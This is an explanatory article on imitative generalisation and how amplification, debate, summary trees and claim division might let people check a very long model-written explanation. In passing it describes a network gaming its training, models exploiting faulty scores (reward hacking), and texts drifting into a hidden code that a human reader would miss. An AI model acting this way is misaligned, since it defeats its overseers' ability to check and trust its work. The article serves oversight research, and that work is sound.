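# Using amplification or debate to help a person read and check a very long machine-written explanation

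## The proposal and the reading problem it answers

Imitative generalisation, or learning the prior, is a way of training machine-learning systems in which whatever a system learns from data must be put into a text that a person can use and judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in 2020, and Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, restated it in simpler form in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Because the text might be far too long for anyone to read, Christiano suggested using two existing training methods, amplification and debate, to give the reader help from other models. Nobody has yet shown that such help would let a person rely on a text they have not read.

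This difficulty is part of a wider problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to judge work that one could neither do nor check alone. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation that a model has written for readers who do not understand the science.

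### Where the text comes from

Suppose a developer has a dataset D of questions x with known answers y, and wants answers to a different set of questions, D\*. In Christiano's example, D holds forecasting questions from the last few years, and D\* holds questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual method is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D\*. But many rules can fit D equally well and still give different answers on D\*. Which rule the network learns depends on its architecture and the details of its training. Researchers call this built-in bias toward some rules over others the network's prior, and there is little reason to expect it to match what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

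Some of the resulting errors are innocent, but others might not be. Barnes told Daniel Filan on AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, that she worries about a network that reasons about its own training and works out how to score well. If D contains labelling mistakes, such a network reproduces them and outscores an honest model of the world. On D\*, where people may be unable to check the answers, it could behave in any way.

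Christiano reaches his proposal by relaxing an easy case. When D and D\* are both small, the developer can hire a person to study D and answer every question in D\*. When only D\* is large, the person answers a random sample of it, and a network learns to imitate those answers and handles the rest. The network then faces only questions from the same pool as its training examples, which is where neural networks are most dependable, and the leap from D to D\* is the person's own. (Christiano concedes that this secures good average quality only. A failure too rare to turn up in the sample could survive.)

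When D holds billions of examples, no person can study it, and here the explanatory text, Z, comes in. The person learns from Z instead of from D. A search looks for the text with the highest score on this objective:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives Z before looking at D. The function f(y | x, Z) is a model's estimate of how likely a person would consider answer y to question x if they took everything in Z as true. Developers need a model because the sum may run over billions of examples, and people can judge only a sample of them. Each judgement concerns one example, so nobody has to take in D as a whole.

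Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the objective is Bayes' rule, with one human judgement of how believable the text was beforehand multiplied by another of how well it accounts for the data. Barnes spells out this correspondence in an appendix. Z can include uncertain claims, such as that a disease's reproduction number is between 2 and 3. Barnes stressed on AXRP that the aim is a good distribution over hypotheses rather than a single best guess.

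### The husky example

Barnes explains the scheme with photographs of dogs. D is a set of photographs with breed labels, and D\* is a set without labels. The available helpers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart and have no reference book. Every husky in D happens to stand on snow, while some huskies in D\* stand on grass.

Two rules fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. The other is that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Ordinary training doesn't particularly favor the first rule, and a network that learns the second will mislabel huskies on grass.

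In Barnes's version Z is a guidebook, a string of instructions for labelling the photographs. The procedure runs as follows:

1. People judge how plausible different guidebooks are, and a model learns to predict these judgements.
2. People label photographs on the assumption that a given guidebook is correct, and a model learns to predict how probable they would find each label.
3. A search finds the guidebook with the highest total, plausibility plus fit to the labels in D.
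4. People take the winning guidebook and label a sample of D\*, and a final model learns to imitate them on the remainder.

To see what each term contributes, suppose that D has 100 photographs of huskies, and that people using either rule give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each one. Both rules then score 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5, so the photographs don't favor either rule. If people find the wolf-like description a thousand times more plausible than the one about white pixels, its total score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

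The same arithmetic lets data outweigh human judgments of plausibility. A claim that people find a thousand times less plausible than its rival starts ln 1000, about 6.9, behind. If it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, it gains ln 9, about 2.2, on every example where the two differ, and it overtakes the rival on the fourth. Human priors therefore decide only where the data provide little or no evidence either way. That is the purpose of the scheme, but it also means that a bad prior goes uncorrected on those questions.

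In practice, people can't assign a numerical probability to a guidebook, so Barnes would ask them which of two guidebooks is more likely and train a model on their comparisons. She also acknowledges that the example is artificial, since breed guides exist and labellers without them could probably study D and write their own notes. The scheme is worth using only when the pattern in the data is too complicated for people to extract, and the guidebook will then probably be long.

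### Using the text and checking it

The objective requires a person to use the text by answering "what follows about x if Z is true?" and to check it by answering "is Z plausible?"

Someone using the guidebook has to set aside their own beliefs about dogs and photographs, while someone checking it has to use all of them. Given the white-pixel rule, a good labeller calls a snowy photograph of a greyhound a husky, because otherwise the score would measure the labeller's knowledge instead of the information in the guidebook.

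They also differ in how much of the text they depend on. A person labeling one photograph needs the entries for the few breeds that look similar, and perhaps a general note on puppies or lighting. The plausibility of the guidebook, by contrast, depends on every claim in it and on how the claims fit together, which makes Prior(Z) hard to compute even with assistance.

People still need to check a text that helps them answer questions correctly. On AXRP, Barnes described a "text" that only tells people to copy the output of a large neural network. People who follow this instruction get all the answers in D right, but they are still trusting a black box on D\*. Only the plausibility term can prevent this. People would have to give this instruction a low enough plausibility score that a text explaining what the network has learned could beat it. Barnes thought this was feasible in principle but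 was unsure how to arrange it.

### Amplification, distillation, debate and the judge

Amplification lets a person answer a question that is too hard to answer alone. The person splits it into easier questions, gives these to model assistants, and combines their answers. The assistants may split their questions again. For example, to check whether the guidebook's treatment of northern breeds is coherent, a person might have one assistant list the traits in each entry and another look for entries that conflict. A person could follow each step, although the whole tree of steps may be enormous.

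Running a full tree of assistants for every question would take too much computation, so developers use distillation, which trains one model to directly give the answer that the person with many assistants would have given. The new model can then serve as a more capable assistant in the next round. If the tree's answers contain a systematic mistake, the distilled model learns it too.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. The notes to Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* open with the abstract of the paper that introduced the method. The abstract presents debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, for tasks "too complicated for a human to directly judge". The models learn by playing against copies of themselves. Each side benefits from exposing an error in the other's case, and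 the hope is that honest argument becomes the winning strategy even though the judge knows less than either debater.

The judge is the person who decides a debate or a check, or a model standing in for that person. Barnes pointed out on AXRP that developers don't need a person to judge every debate, because they can train a model to predict the person's verdicts and use it as the judge. They can also skip most debates by asking a trained debater for an answer as though a debate were about to follow, so that it gives an answer it could defend. Each substitution saves human time but replaces a person with a learned imitation.

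### When nobody can read the text

Christiano's first version of Z was a few pages of background material. Such a short Z keeps the reader in control but limits the information the system can use. A person with a few pages of notes will probably predict worse than a network trained on billions of examples, and developers are unlikely to adopt a safer method that performs much worse. So Christiano expanded Z into something like a library of books, containing facts about the world and rules of thumb that have worked.

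No judge could read the whole library, so in Christiano's proposal two capable models debate what to predict about x, assuming everything in the library is true, and cite small passages from it. The judge reads almost nothing except those passages. On AXRP, Barnes described the corresponding arrangement for checking the text. One debater picks out a passage from what she called a "giant wall of text" and argues that the passage is unreasonable and should lower the plausibility of the whole.

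Debate also benefits from this arrangement. On the AXRP podcast, Barnes described two debaters who disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One wants to use conservation of energy and the other wants to use forces, and neither can prove that its approach is better. Each has only its experience with many earlier problems. Without Z, the judge would have to check that experience by going back through the training examples every time such a dispute arose. With Z, the developer goes over the data once, and later debaters can settle such disputes by citing the passage in Z on when energy arguments tend to succeed.

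Suppose that Z has one million words. At 250 words a minute, a patient expert could read it once in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. The objective, however, requires more than one reading, because the search compares many candidate texts and needs a plausibility verdict on each. Reading a thousand candidates would take one person about 33 years at 2,000 working hours a year, though less if the candidates share most of their words. A person who has read the whole text also will not remember all of it when a question about one photograph arrives. One million words is a useful size to consider because a person could still read the whole text once and compare their conclusions with those of delegated readers or debaters. At a trillion words, a single reading would take about 33,000 working years, so no such comparison would be possible.

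Barnes hopes that "something like amplification or debate" will let a person deal with the text. In a footnote she sets a fairly demanding requirement, that the help come from an aligned model (one that is honestly trying to do what the person wants) with enough time and capacity to read Z, work with it and bring the relevant parts to the person. This comes close to assuming what the scheme is meant to deliver. The person no longer has to trust the network that learned from D, but does have to trust whatever chooses the passages. Amplification and debate are attempts to justify that trust instead of assuming it, and the proposal depends mostly on whether they can.

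Neither Barnes nor Christiano claimed to have a finished method. Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and told AXRP a few months later that she did not think they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", only a direction that looked right. Christiano was more hopeful, but he wrote that his argument was nowhere near a convincing case for feasibility, and he named two large problems. The search for Z might be much harder than fitting a network to D, in which case few developers would bother. The predictions might also be no better than a person's explicit reasoning from notes, which is the problem the library and its debaters are meant to solve.

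### Why the predictions must pass through the text

A commenter asked Barnes whether her proposal differed in any important way from a simpler plan of training a model to predict, having it write an explanation alongside each prediction, and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. She answered that under the simpler plan nothing ties the explanation to the reasoning that produced the prediction. A model could predict huskies from white pixels and write fluently about pointed ears. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from Z, and the score of Z depends on how well they do. A guidebook about pointed ears therefore gets credit only if pointed ears help people label the photographs.

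Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a small example of how an explanation produced after a model is trained can be only loosely tied to the model. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple, known formula with four inputs, trained several kinds of model that all predicted the scores with low error, and applied SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. In the true formula, credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 against 24). The SHAP values for a convolutional network reversed that order (22.6 against 25.4), even though the network predicted the scores accurately.

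Li's remedy resembles Barnes's answer. One language model writes an explanation, another predicts from it, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are wrong. Li reports better accuracy than strong existing methods on customer churn, clinical survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform. If the results hold up, predicting from a written explanation need not reduce accuracy, at least for tables of data. But models fill all three roles, so the loop leaves out the human reader on whom Christiano's scheme depends.

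That omission can matter a great deal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, in words, and another to rebuild the state from those words alone. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The descriptions were mostly readable and often informative, but they also contained plainly false claims about the input. The researchers note that nothing in their training objective requires the words to be readable or to bear on the meaning of what they encode.

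A follow-up experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), tested this weakness by beginning the training with descriptions that another model had been asked to make false. After training, the system recovered 68 per cent of the variation, against 70 per cent for one that had started from honest descriptions, yet 99.3 per cent of its claims still failed a check against the passage. The experimenters suspect that the few accurate details, such as the passage's last word, carried most of the information, or that the rebuilding model had learned to decode falsehoods that varied systematically with the input. The test used one fairly small model and a modest amount of data, and another language model did the grading. Even so, it shows that a text can carry information without being true if the model that reads it has learned to decode it.

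Christiano's objective guards against this because developers train f only to imitate what a person would conclude from Z, never to get the answers in D right. A false sentence that secretly encodes a true answer is then useless, because a person would read it literally. The safeguard holds only as long as f imitates people faithfully. If developers let f and Z adapt to each other to improve accuracy on D, Z could drift into a private code that still looked like English, and a reader who sampled a few pages of a million-word text might not notice.

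The closest thing to a practical trial used much shorter texts. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Caleb Biddulph and his co-authors improved a language model's performance by rewriting its standing instructions instead of adjusting its internal weights, so that a person could read what the process had learned. They did this in three settings with deliberately faulty scoring, and where the model learned to exploit the fault, the instructions usually described the trick in plain English. In two of the three settings, however, no set of instructions matched the score that ordinary training reached. A reader could also miss a trick, because in a few cases an automated editor deleted the main description but left harmless-looking phrases that still caused some of the behaviour. One commenter noted the work's similarity to imitative generalisation and said they knew of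 no experiments on imitative generalisation itself.

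## Choosing a form for the text, and how long it has to be

The experiments in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* produced instructions short enough for a person to read carefully, and ordinary prose suited them. Prose may work much less well for a text that has to hold everything a large network has learned from billions of examples. Christiano and Barnes considered four forms for such a text: prose written out in full, prose that a model supplies a word at a time on request, a tree of statements that unpack into further statements, and a neural network with written notes on its parts. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes asks three things of the text, called Z: that it can capture anything a network could learn, that a search can find a good one, and that people can understand it. It isn't clear that any of the four forms meets all three requirements.

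### Prose written out in full

Anyone can open a written text at any page and quote from it without special tools. Christiano thought that if amplification and debate work at all, text is in some sense "universal", so that enough of it could express whatever a model knows. That leaves open how much text is enough, and he allowed that complex beliefs might take a text many orders of magnitude larger than the network that predicts from it. A network may use concepts that people lack, and explaining a single "word" of its internal language might take many paragraphs of English.

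Prose is also hard to search. Developers train a network using a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the score. Sentences have no gradient, because there is no small step from "fluffy" towards "skinny". Barnes and Christiano both suggested having people write candidate texts, training a model to imitate how they do it, and searching over what the model would write. Christiano's version depends on two assumptions: that imitating people's exploration is easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching the imitator's compact internal codes is easier than searching for a neural network directly. He found both plausible but had no experiments to support them.

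Barnes thought the biggest problem was whether some kinds of knowledge can be put into words at a workable length. People learn dog breeds more easily from a few photographs than from a description, and labellers who look for listed features may do worse than people who just recognise the dog. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes up its three-dimensional shape.

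In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano went on to found, used the protein example to argue that explanations may take too much computation to obtain. One developer might train a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, while another trains a model that can explain step by step why a given protein folds as it does. The explaining model might well need far more computation to train. ARC wanted a safe method that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, and a developer working within that limit might never obtain the explanation, even if one exists. ARC raised this as an objection to using AI assistants to speed up ordinary science. It suggested imitative generalisation as a possible way round the problem, because a direct search for the beliefs that predict best might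 find knowledge that science would reach too slowly.

The prompt experiments give a little evidence on whether written instructions sometimes fell short of ordinary training because of the limits of language or because the search missed better ones. Biddulph and his co-authors suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words, but they also point out that their optimiser makes a few large edits where ordinary training makes many small adjustments. When they showed the optimiser examples of a conventionally trained model at work, its instructions improved and the gap narrowed, so at least part of the shortfall came from the search.

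Another advantage of prose is that people can edit it. When the experimenters deleted the exploitative passages and kept the rest, the model generally exploited the scoring less and did better at the real task. But the instructions included only what the model needed to be told. In an early version of a word-chain game, the model already left out criticism of its own work before any optimisation, so the instructions didn't need to mention this habit. The length of a text therefore depends on what its reader already knows, and a short text may leave out the assumptions that most need checking.

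### Prose supplied on request

For a text of trillions of words, Christiano suggested using a second model, Mz, that would take a number i and return the i-th word. A debater could cite a passage by asking for words 400,001 to 400,200, and nobody would have to write out the rest.

Christiano still thought this arrangement was unlikely to work, because it could make Mz's job too hard. He only outlined his reason, but the guidebook to dog breeds illustrates a possible problem. A language model normally writes each word after reading the words before it. If Mz were asked for word 600,000, it would have to choose a word that fits the surrounding words, which it may never have produced, and that agrees with an entry on huskies half a million words away. It would have to work out the layout of the whole book again for every word.

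The search also becomes more complicated, because the function f, which predicts what a person would conclude from Z, cannot practically take an entire model as input. Christiano therefore gave Mz a second input, a compact code z, with each code standing for a different text. The search runs over codes, and f and the plausibility model query Mz whenever they need a passage. The result is a code that no person can read, together with a model that can turn any piece of it into readable text.

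A commenter on Christiano's proposal worried that using assistants to help a person work with a huge Z would bring back the original problem, because the assistants are learned models themselves. If they are trained on D and then used on D\*, they have to generalize to unfamiliar questions, and the scheme was meant to avoid relying on a network to do that. Christiano replied that developers should never do this, and should instead train the assistants on questions from both sets or train separate assistants for each.

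He had a further answer for Mz. A passage that came up only on D\* would be dangerous, because nobody would have seen how Mz behaves there. But training gives the model that assesses plausibility an incentive to look up every passage, since a passage that doesn't help with D shows that the text is needlessly complicated. Every word should therefore come up somewhere in the assistants' tree of questions, even if no person asks for it directly. This only works if the plausibility check covers the whole text, which would be hard for a trillion words.

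### A tree of statements

Christiano had more hope for a tree, which he took from one of his earlier designs, for systems that store memories in a form their overseer cannot read. The design starts with snippets of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message consists of one snippet, called the head, and a list of further messages that the head can refer to. The head might be "A husky looks like [1], except for [2]", where [1] describes a wolf, [2] lists the differences, and each can refer to further messages. The size of a message is one plus the sizes of all the messages in its list, so the husky message has size 3 if both of its references are single snippets. Christiano limited messages to a size of 1,000.

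The design then compresses whole messages into single symbols:

1. Developers train an assistant to work with snippets.
2. A person with many copies of this assistant can handle messages of up to 1,000 snippets.
3. An encoder learns to turn each message into one symbol of a richer language, and a decoder learns to turn the symbol back into a message. The person and the assistants judge whether the restored message is a good reconstruction.
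4. Developers train a more capable assistant to work directly with the new symbols. A person with copies of this assistant can handle messages of up to 1,000 symbols, and the process starts again from step 3.

Each round multiplies the possible length by 1,000. One symbol from the second round unpacks into as many as 1,000 symbols from the first, and each of these into as many as 1,000 snippets, which makes 1,000,000 snippets in all. At 250 words a minute, a five-second snippet has about 20 words, which gives the following upper limits:

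| Rounds of compression | Snippets in one symbol | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 20 million |
| 3 | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion |

Two rounds are more than enough for the one-million-word explanation, and four would cover a trillion words. Mz's task also becomes easier, because it only has to unpack one symbol into one message at a time instead of finding word 600,000 from scratch. Someone who follows one path through four rounds decodes four messages and could read every snippet in the last one in about 83 minutes.

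Only that last message is in English. The three above it consist of symbols that a person can't understand without assistants trained to work with them, and those assistants learned from people who relied on the previous round's assistants. If the first assistants misjudge which reconstructions are good, the later ones inherit the mistake. The encoder also can't preserve everything when compressing a message, so it keeps what the overseer thinks is important. An exception to the husky entry that seemed minor in the first round may be gone by the third. Christiano called it "completely unclear" whether the design was realistic.

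### A network with written notes

Barnes answered the objection about vision and proteins by letting part of Z stay a neural network. Z would be the network's weights and notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and the final neuron indicates a husky. People who take the notes as true can label a photograph by running the network. They can also see which parts are active, such as the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat, and use this to answer other questions about the picture.

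She illustrates the gain with a blind person who has to label the photographs. Prose instructions would have to be enormously long, because they would have to explain how to calculate edges from individual pixels and build up from there. If detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats are already labelled, the job becomes manageable, and the person doesn't need to know how the ear detector works. The search also becomes easier, because developers can first train the network on D in the ordinary way, so that it already contains useful features of dogs, and then adjust weights and notes together.

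The hard part is making the notes true. Every husky in D stands on snow, so a network whose snow detector is labelled "husky" does just as well on D as one with correct labels. To tell them apart, Barnes relies on the plausibility term, for which people judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. If they see that the snow detector can set off the husky detector with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they can reject the connection as implausible. But this check depends on the snow detector having the right label. If its note read "fluffy coat", the same connection would look sensible. The false claims in the autoencoders' descriptions are some reason to take this possibility seriously.

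Leaving parts unopened is also risky, because an ear detector that fails on the photographs in D\* will mislead everyone who trusts its label. To that extent, people are again relying on the network to generalise. In the extreme case, the only note is that the final neuron gives the correct breed, which is the black box Barnes warned about on AXRP. How much an annotated network improves on that depends on how finely the notes divide the network, and finer notes make the text longer again. At 20 words a note, one million words would cover 50,000 components.

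Barnes thought her annotated network was closely related to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and then apply that knowledge without ever running the network. Microscope AI extracts something understandable after training, whereas imitative generalisation searches for it from the start. To show what the result might look like, she pointed to OpenAI Microscope, a collection of several kinds of visualisation for every significant neuron and layer in a set of vision networks. The team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by exploring it. That is encouraging, but people are already good at vision, and Barnes thought it hard to say whether such tools let a person use everything a network knows.

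More recent work tries to make networks themselves easier to annotate. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) adds a training pressure that pushes the units of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to carry separate information. With stronger pressure, the network reuses its circuits less, but each concept sits in a single unit that a person can edit, and each prediction gets a short explanation in terms of a few named operations. Oskin reports that quality stayed level with a conventional network throughout. If that holds at larger scale, developers would not have to accept worse predictions to get better notes. Z can still be long even when the explanation of each prediction is short, because Z has to cover every operation that any prediction might use.

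### How large Z has to be

In his proposal, Christiano imagined Z as much larger than a neural network, with a network such as Mz standing in for it. A commenter suggested that the scheme made more sense on the opposite assumption, that the important content of D fits into a much smaller core. If D recorded the movements of the planets, for example, Z could be the laws of physics. The commenter questioned the need for Z without such a core, since assistants who can navigate an enormous Z might as well consult D directly.

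Christiano answered that assistants with access to D would still have to work out how to use it, at least as well as ordinary training does. But he accepted the idea of a core. The weights of a trained network are already a condensed version of D, and Z only has to compete with the network, so he now expected Z to be roughly as large as the weights. He had moved away from the very large Z partly because of obfuscated arguments (long arguments with a wrong conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step). He also no longer wanted Mz to output everything the network had learned. Z would have to reflect the network's structure, which makes it similar to Barnes's annotated version.

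This made him less confident in the scheme. If a competitive Z has to look much like a network's weights, finding one that people can reason with seems very hard, and he wondered whether the proposal had only restated the original problem. He decided to start with the case where a person has enough time to examine all of Z, even if Z is as large as the weights. If that worked, he expected that extending it to people with limited time would be straightforward.

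For a network with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, "plenty of time" would mean 33 working years to read Z once, at one word per parameter. The one-million-word explanation is a thousandth of that length. It could be enough for a narrow task such as labelling dogs, but on Christiano's later estimate it is far too short to hold what a large general model has learned. He also leaves the question of delegated reading for later. He is confident that it would be the easy part, but this is only an expectation.

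ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a reason to doubt that reading time is the main obstacle. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, and asks how people could learn whether the diamond is still there if someone has fooled the camera. It describes a person's beliefs as a Bayes net, a set of variables such as "diamond" and "robber" joined by probabilities, and treats imitative generalisation as a search for the change to this net that gives the best predictions. The hope is that the search adds new variables, perhaps about transistors, and keeps the "diamond" variable as it was. In the worst case, the best net discards the familiar variables. A person who adopted it could predict every camera image and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch.

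The plausibility term should give a higher score to a text that uses familiar concepts, but making that text a thousand times more probable adds only 6.9 to its score. By comparison, an average gain of 0.001 in log probability per example adds 1,000,000 over a billion examples.

ARC thought people might still be able to study the strange net directly and find where the diamond is in it, much as they might study the source code of a simulation they lived in. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it, and finding it might take a few years, where discovering the code unaided would have taken tens of thousands. But ARC wanted a procedure that people could follow for any net, and it had none. ARC also rejects a proposal if it can conceive of a single case where the proposal fails, so the mismatch is one that could happen, not one it predicted. If the mismatch did happen, a shorter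 text would not help. A guidebook written entirely in statistics about pixels could fit on ten pages and label every husky correctly, but its reader still couldn't look up whether the dog in the photograph was a puppy.

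## Dividing the text into parts a person can judge

Even if the search finds a text that uses familiar concepts, one million words is too long for a judge to keep in mind. Anyone using or checking the text has to work on parts small enough to judge in one sitting. Where the text is divided determines what a judge sees, and the effect of a single bad part depends on the rule for combining verdicts.

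### Four ways to cut

The simplest way is to cut the text into chunks of equal length. No model has to decide where a thought begins or ends. Every word lands in exactly one part, so nobody can hide a passage by leaving it out, which suits a check that has to cover the whole text. But a cut may fall in the middle of an argument. To reduce this problem, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a system for checking facts in model output, cuts at paragraph breaks where it can and also shows the model the preceding chunk. Chunks of equal length can also take different amounts of work to check. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns that a fixed policy for dividing text may struggle when some passages hold many more facts than others.

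Dividing the text by claim produces single factual statements, such as "malamutes are heavier than huskies". A judge can look up or test each one separately, which suits reference material. This method also produces far more parts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split ChatGPT's biographies into single facts and found an average of 34.7 in about 155 words. At that rate, a million words would contain about 225,000 claims.

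It makes more sense to divide an argument by inference, so that each part contains a conclusion and the premises it rests on. The judge decides only whether the conclusion follows from those premises. Whether a premise is true is judged in another part, where that premise is the conclusion. Someone has to find the premises first, though, and in a long text they may be hundreds of pages apart or missing altogether.

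Finally, one can divide the text by question, collecting only the parts relevant to x, such as the entries on huskies and malamutes for a photograph of a wolf-like dog. This helps someone use the text but not check all of it. The selection can also pick the wrong parts. In tests on numerical claims, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting a claim into yes-or-no questions made a model's verdicts less accurate, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and led its reasoning off topic.

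Unlike splitting the text into equal chunks, the other ways of dividing it require judgement. For a text this long, a model will make those judgements, and the person then has to trust the model.

### A tree for one million words

Splitting the one-million-word explanation by position gives 2,000 parts of 500 words, each of which takes about two minutes to read. A model can then write a 500-word summary of every ten consecutive parts, summarize every ten of those summaries in the same way, and continue until a single page remains. Unlike Christiano's message tree, this tree of summaries has the full text in plain English at the bottom.

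| Level | Nodes | Words of text each node covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 2,000 | 500 |
| First summaries | 200 | 5,000 |
| Second summaries | 20 | 50,000 |
| Third summaries | 2 | 500,000 |
| Top | 1 | 1,000,000 |

A reader who follows one path from top to bottom reads five nodes, or about 2,500 words, in ten minutes. This assumes every summary mentions what the reader is looking for, so the right branch is obvious. A reader who has to read all the nodes directly below the current one before choosing a branch reads 33 nodes, which takes 66 minutes.

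Somebody also has to check the summaries. Comparing one with the ten nodes below it means reading 5,500 words, which takes 22 minutes. Checking all 223 summaries this way would take about 82 hours, longer than the 67 hours needed to read the text once, but many people could share the work. Each summary of ten nodes still has to leave out nine-tenths of the words beneath it. If the omitted words include an exception for huskies with brown coats, nothing in the summaries will lead a reader to it.

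### From verdicts on parts to a verdict on the whole

An aggregation rule turns verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define it as a simple procedure that all sides accept before a debate begins. The procedure takes a claim, a list of smaller claims and a true-or-false answer to each, and returns an answer to the original claim. If the answers to the smaller claims are all correct, the returned answer must be correct too. The procedure may reject a division, for instance when it is hard to verify that the smaller claims settle the larger one.

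The two rules that matter most here are "all must hold" and "most must hold". Li and colleagues illustrate the second with a claim in social science that counts as true if most published papers in the area are sound and support it. Suppose that there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the debater's 66 statements are false. That is about one in four, and a few spot checks would probably find one. If the debater says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single false statement is enough to overturn it, and an opponent might have to examine all 50. (Li and colleagues turn this difference in sensitivity into a formal measure.)

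Under "all must hold", any text divided into many parts is as fragile as the claim about 50 papers, because one bad part in 2,000 makes the whole false. If each of the 2,000 parts independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole text would be right only about 14 per cent of the time. Likewise, a judge who wrongly fails one good part in every thousand would pass a perfect text only about 14 per cent of the time.

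Requiring only that most parts hold allows for both kinds of mistake, but it would also pass a text with 999 false parts out of 2,000, and one of them might be the definition of a husky. In a tree, a similar rule can pass a text even when most of its parts are not sound. Suppose a summary passes when at least six of the ten nodes below it pass, and the top passes when both of the nodes below it do. The whole text can then pass with only 2 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 432 sound parts out of 2,000. A developer who wants most of the text to be sound has to count the parts directly.

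Under "most must hold", the result also depends on how finely someone divides the text. Liu and colleagues give the example of a two-sentence text. The first sentence places France in Europe, and the second gives its 2026 population as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. Suppose only the year is wrong. VeriScore, an earlier system, keeps the second sentence whole, so only one of two claims is right and the text fails. TriQua counts the population, the year and the exclusion as separate units, so three of four units are right and the text passes. Under "all must hold", the text fails with either system.

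This dependence lets a model pad its text with true statements. Liu and colleagues found that a similar problem can arise unintentionally when TriQua extracted Ronaldo's playing for Corinthians as two separate facts from one sentence about his trophies. They now count such repeats once, which brings their scores closer to human ones, though it doesn't remove trivial true statements.

Christiano's objective treats the text as a single hypothesis, which is true only if everything in it is true, so it favours "all must hold". But he also imagined the text as a library with many rules of thumb, and a library can still be useful when some of its rules fail. One compromise would be to vary the requirement within the tree, so that every definition must hold but only most of the examples must.

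### What fact-checkers have found

The best evidence on dividing a text by claim comes from fact-checking long answers by language models. Min and colleagues asked three commercial models for biographies of 183 people. Annotators divided each biography into single facts, starting from a model's draft, and a second group checked every fact against Wikipedia. The share of supported facts was 42.5 per cent for InstructGPT, 58.3 per cent for ChatGPT and 71.5 per cent for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the argument for dividing text finely is less dated. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40 per cent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have hidden the mix.

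The checking cost about $4 a biography. At that rate, checking one million words would cost about $26,000, which is very little for an account of what a large model has learned. But the annotators could check the biographies against Wikipedia. The explanatory text is supposed to contain knowledge that nobody has written down, so its judges may have no source to check it against.

Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, and the one that judged individual facts best often gave a less accurate overall percentage. It mostly erred by passing facts that Wikipedia did not support, while another checker's mistakes tended to cancel out. Mistakes that cancel out have little effect on a percentage, but any one of them can decide the outcome under "all must hold".

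It is less clear that division improves the verdict on a whole claim. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, noted that some studies had found improvements and others declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) divided claims into their component facts, typically two to four, and accepted a claim only if every fact held. GPT-4's performance barely changed, while the cost rose to between two and four times the original.

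*CREDENCE* (2026) gives a reason to divide anyway. Its example is a medical claim made of three statements, two with strong support and one that got the direction of an effect wrong. When a model judged the claim as a whole, the support for the two good statements outweighed the error, but judging the three separately exposed it. However, the paper's main comparison uses the majority verdict, which would still pass this claim because two of the three statements hold. A rule requiring every statement to hold would reject it.

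In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) traced the conflicting results partly to the evidence that accompanies each part. They divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked each claim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the verdict. A language model then judged the original rumours. The researchers scored its judgments by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

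| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The rumour and all its articles | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, all articles repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

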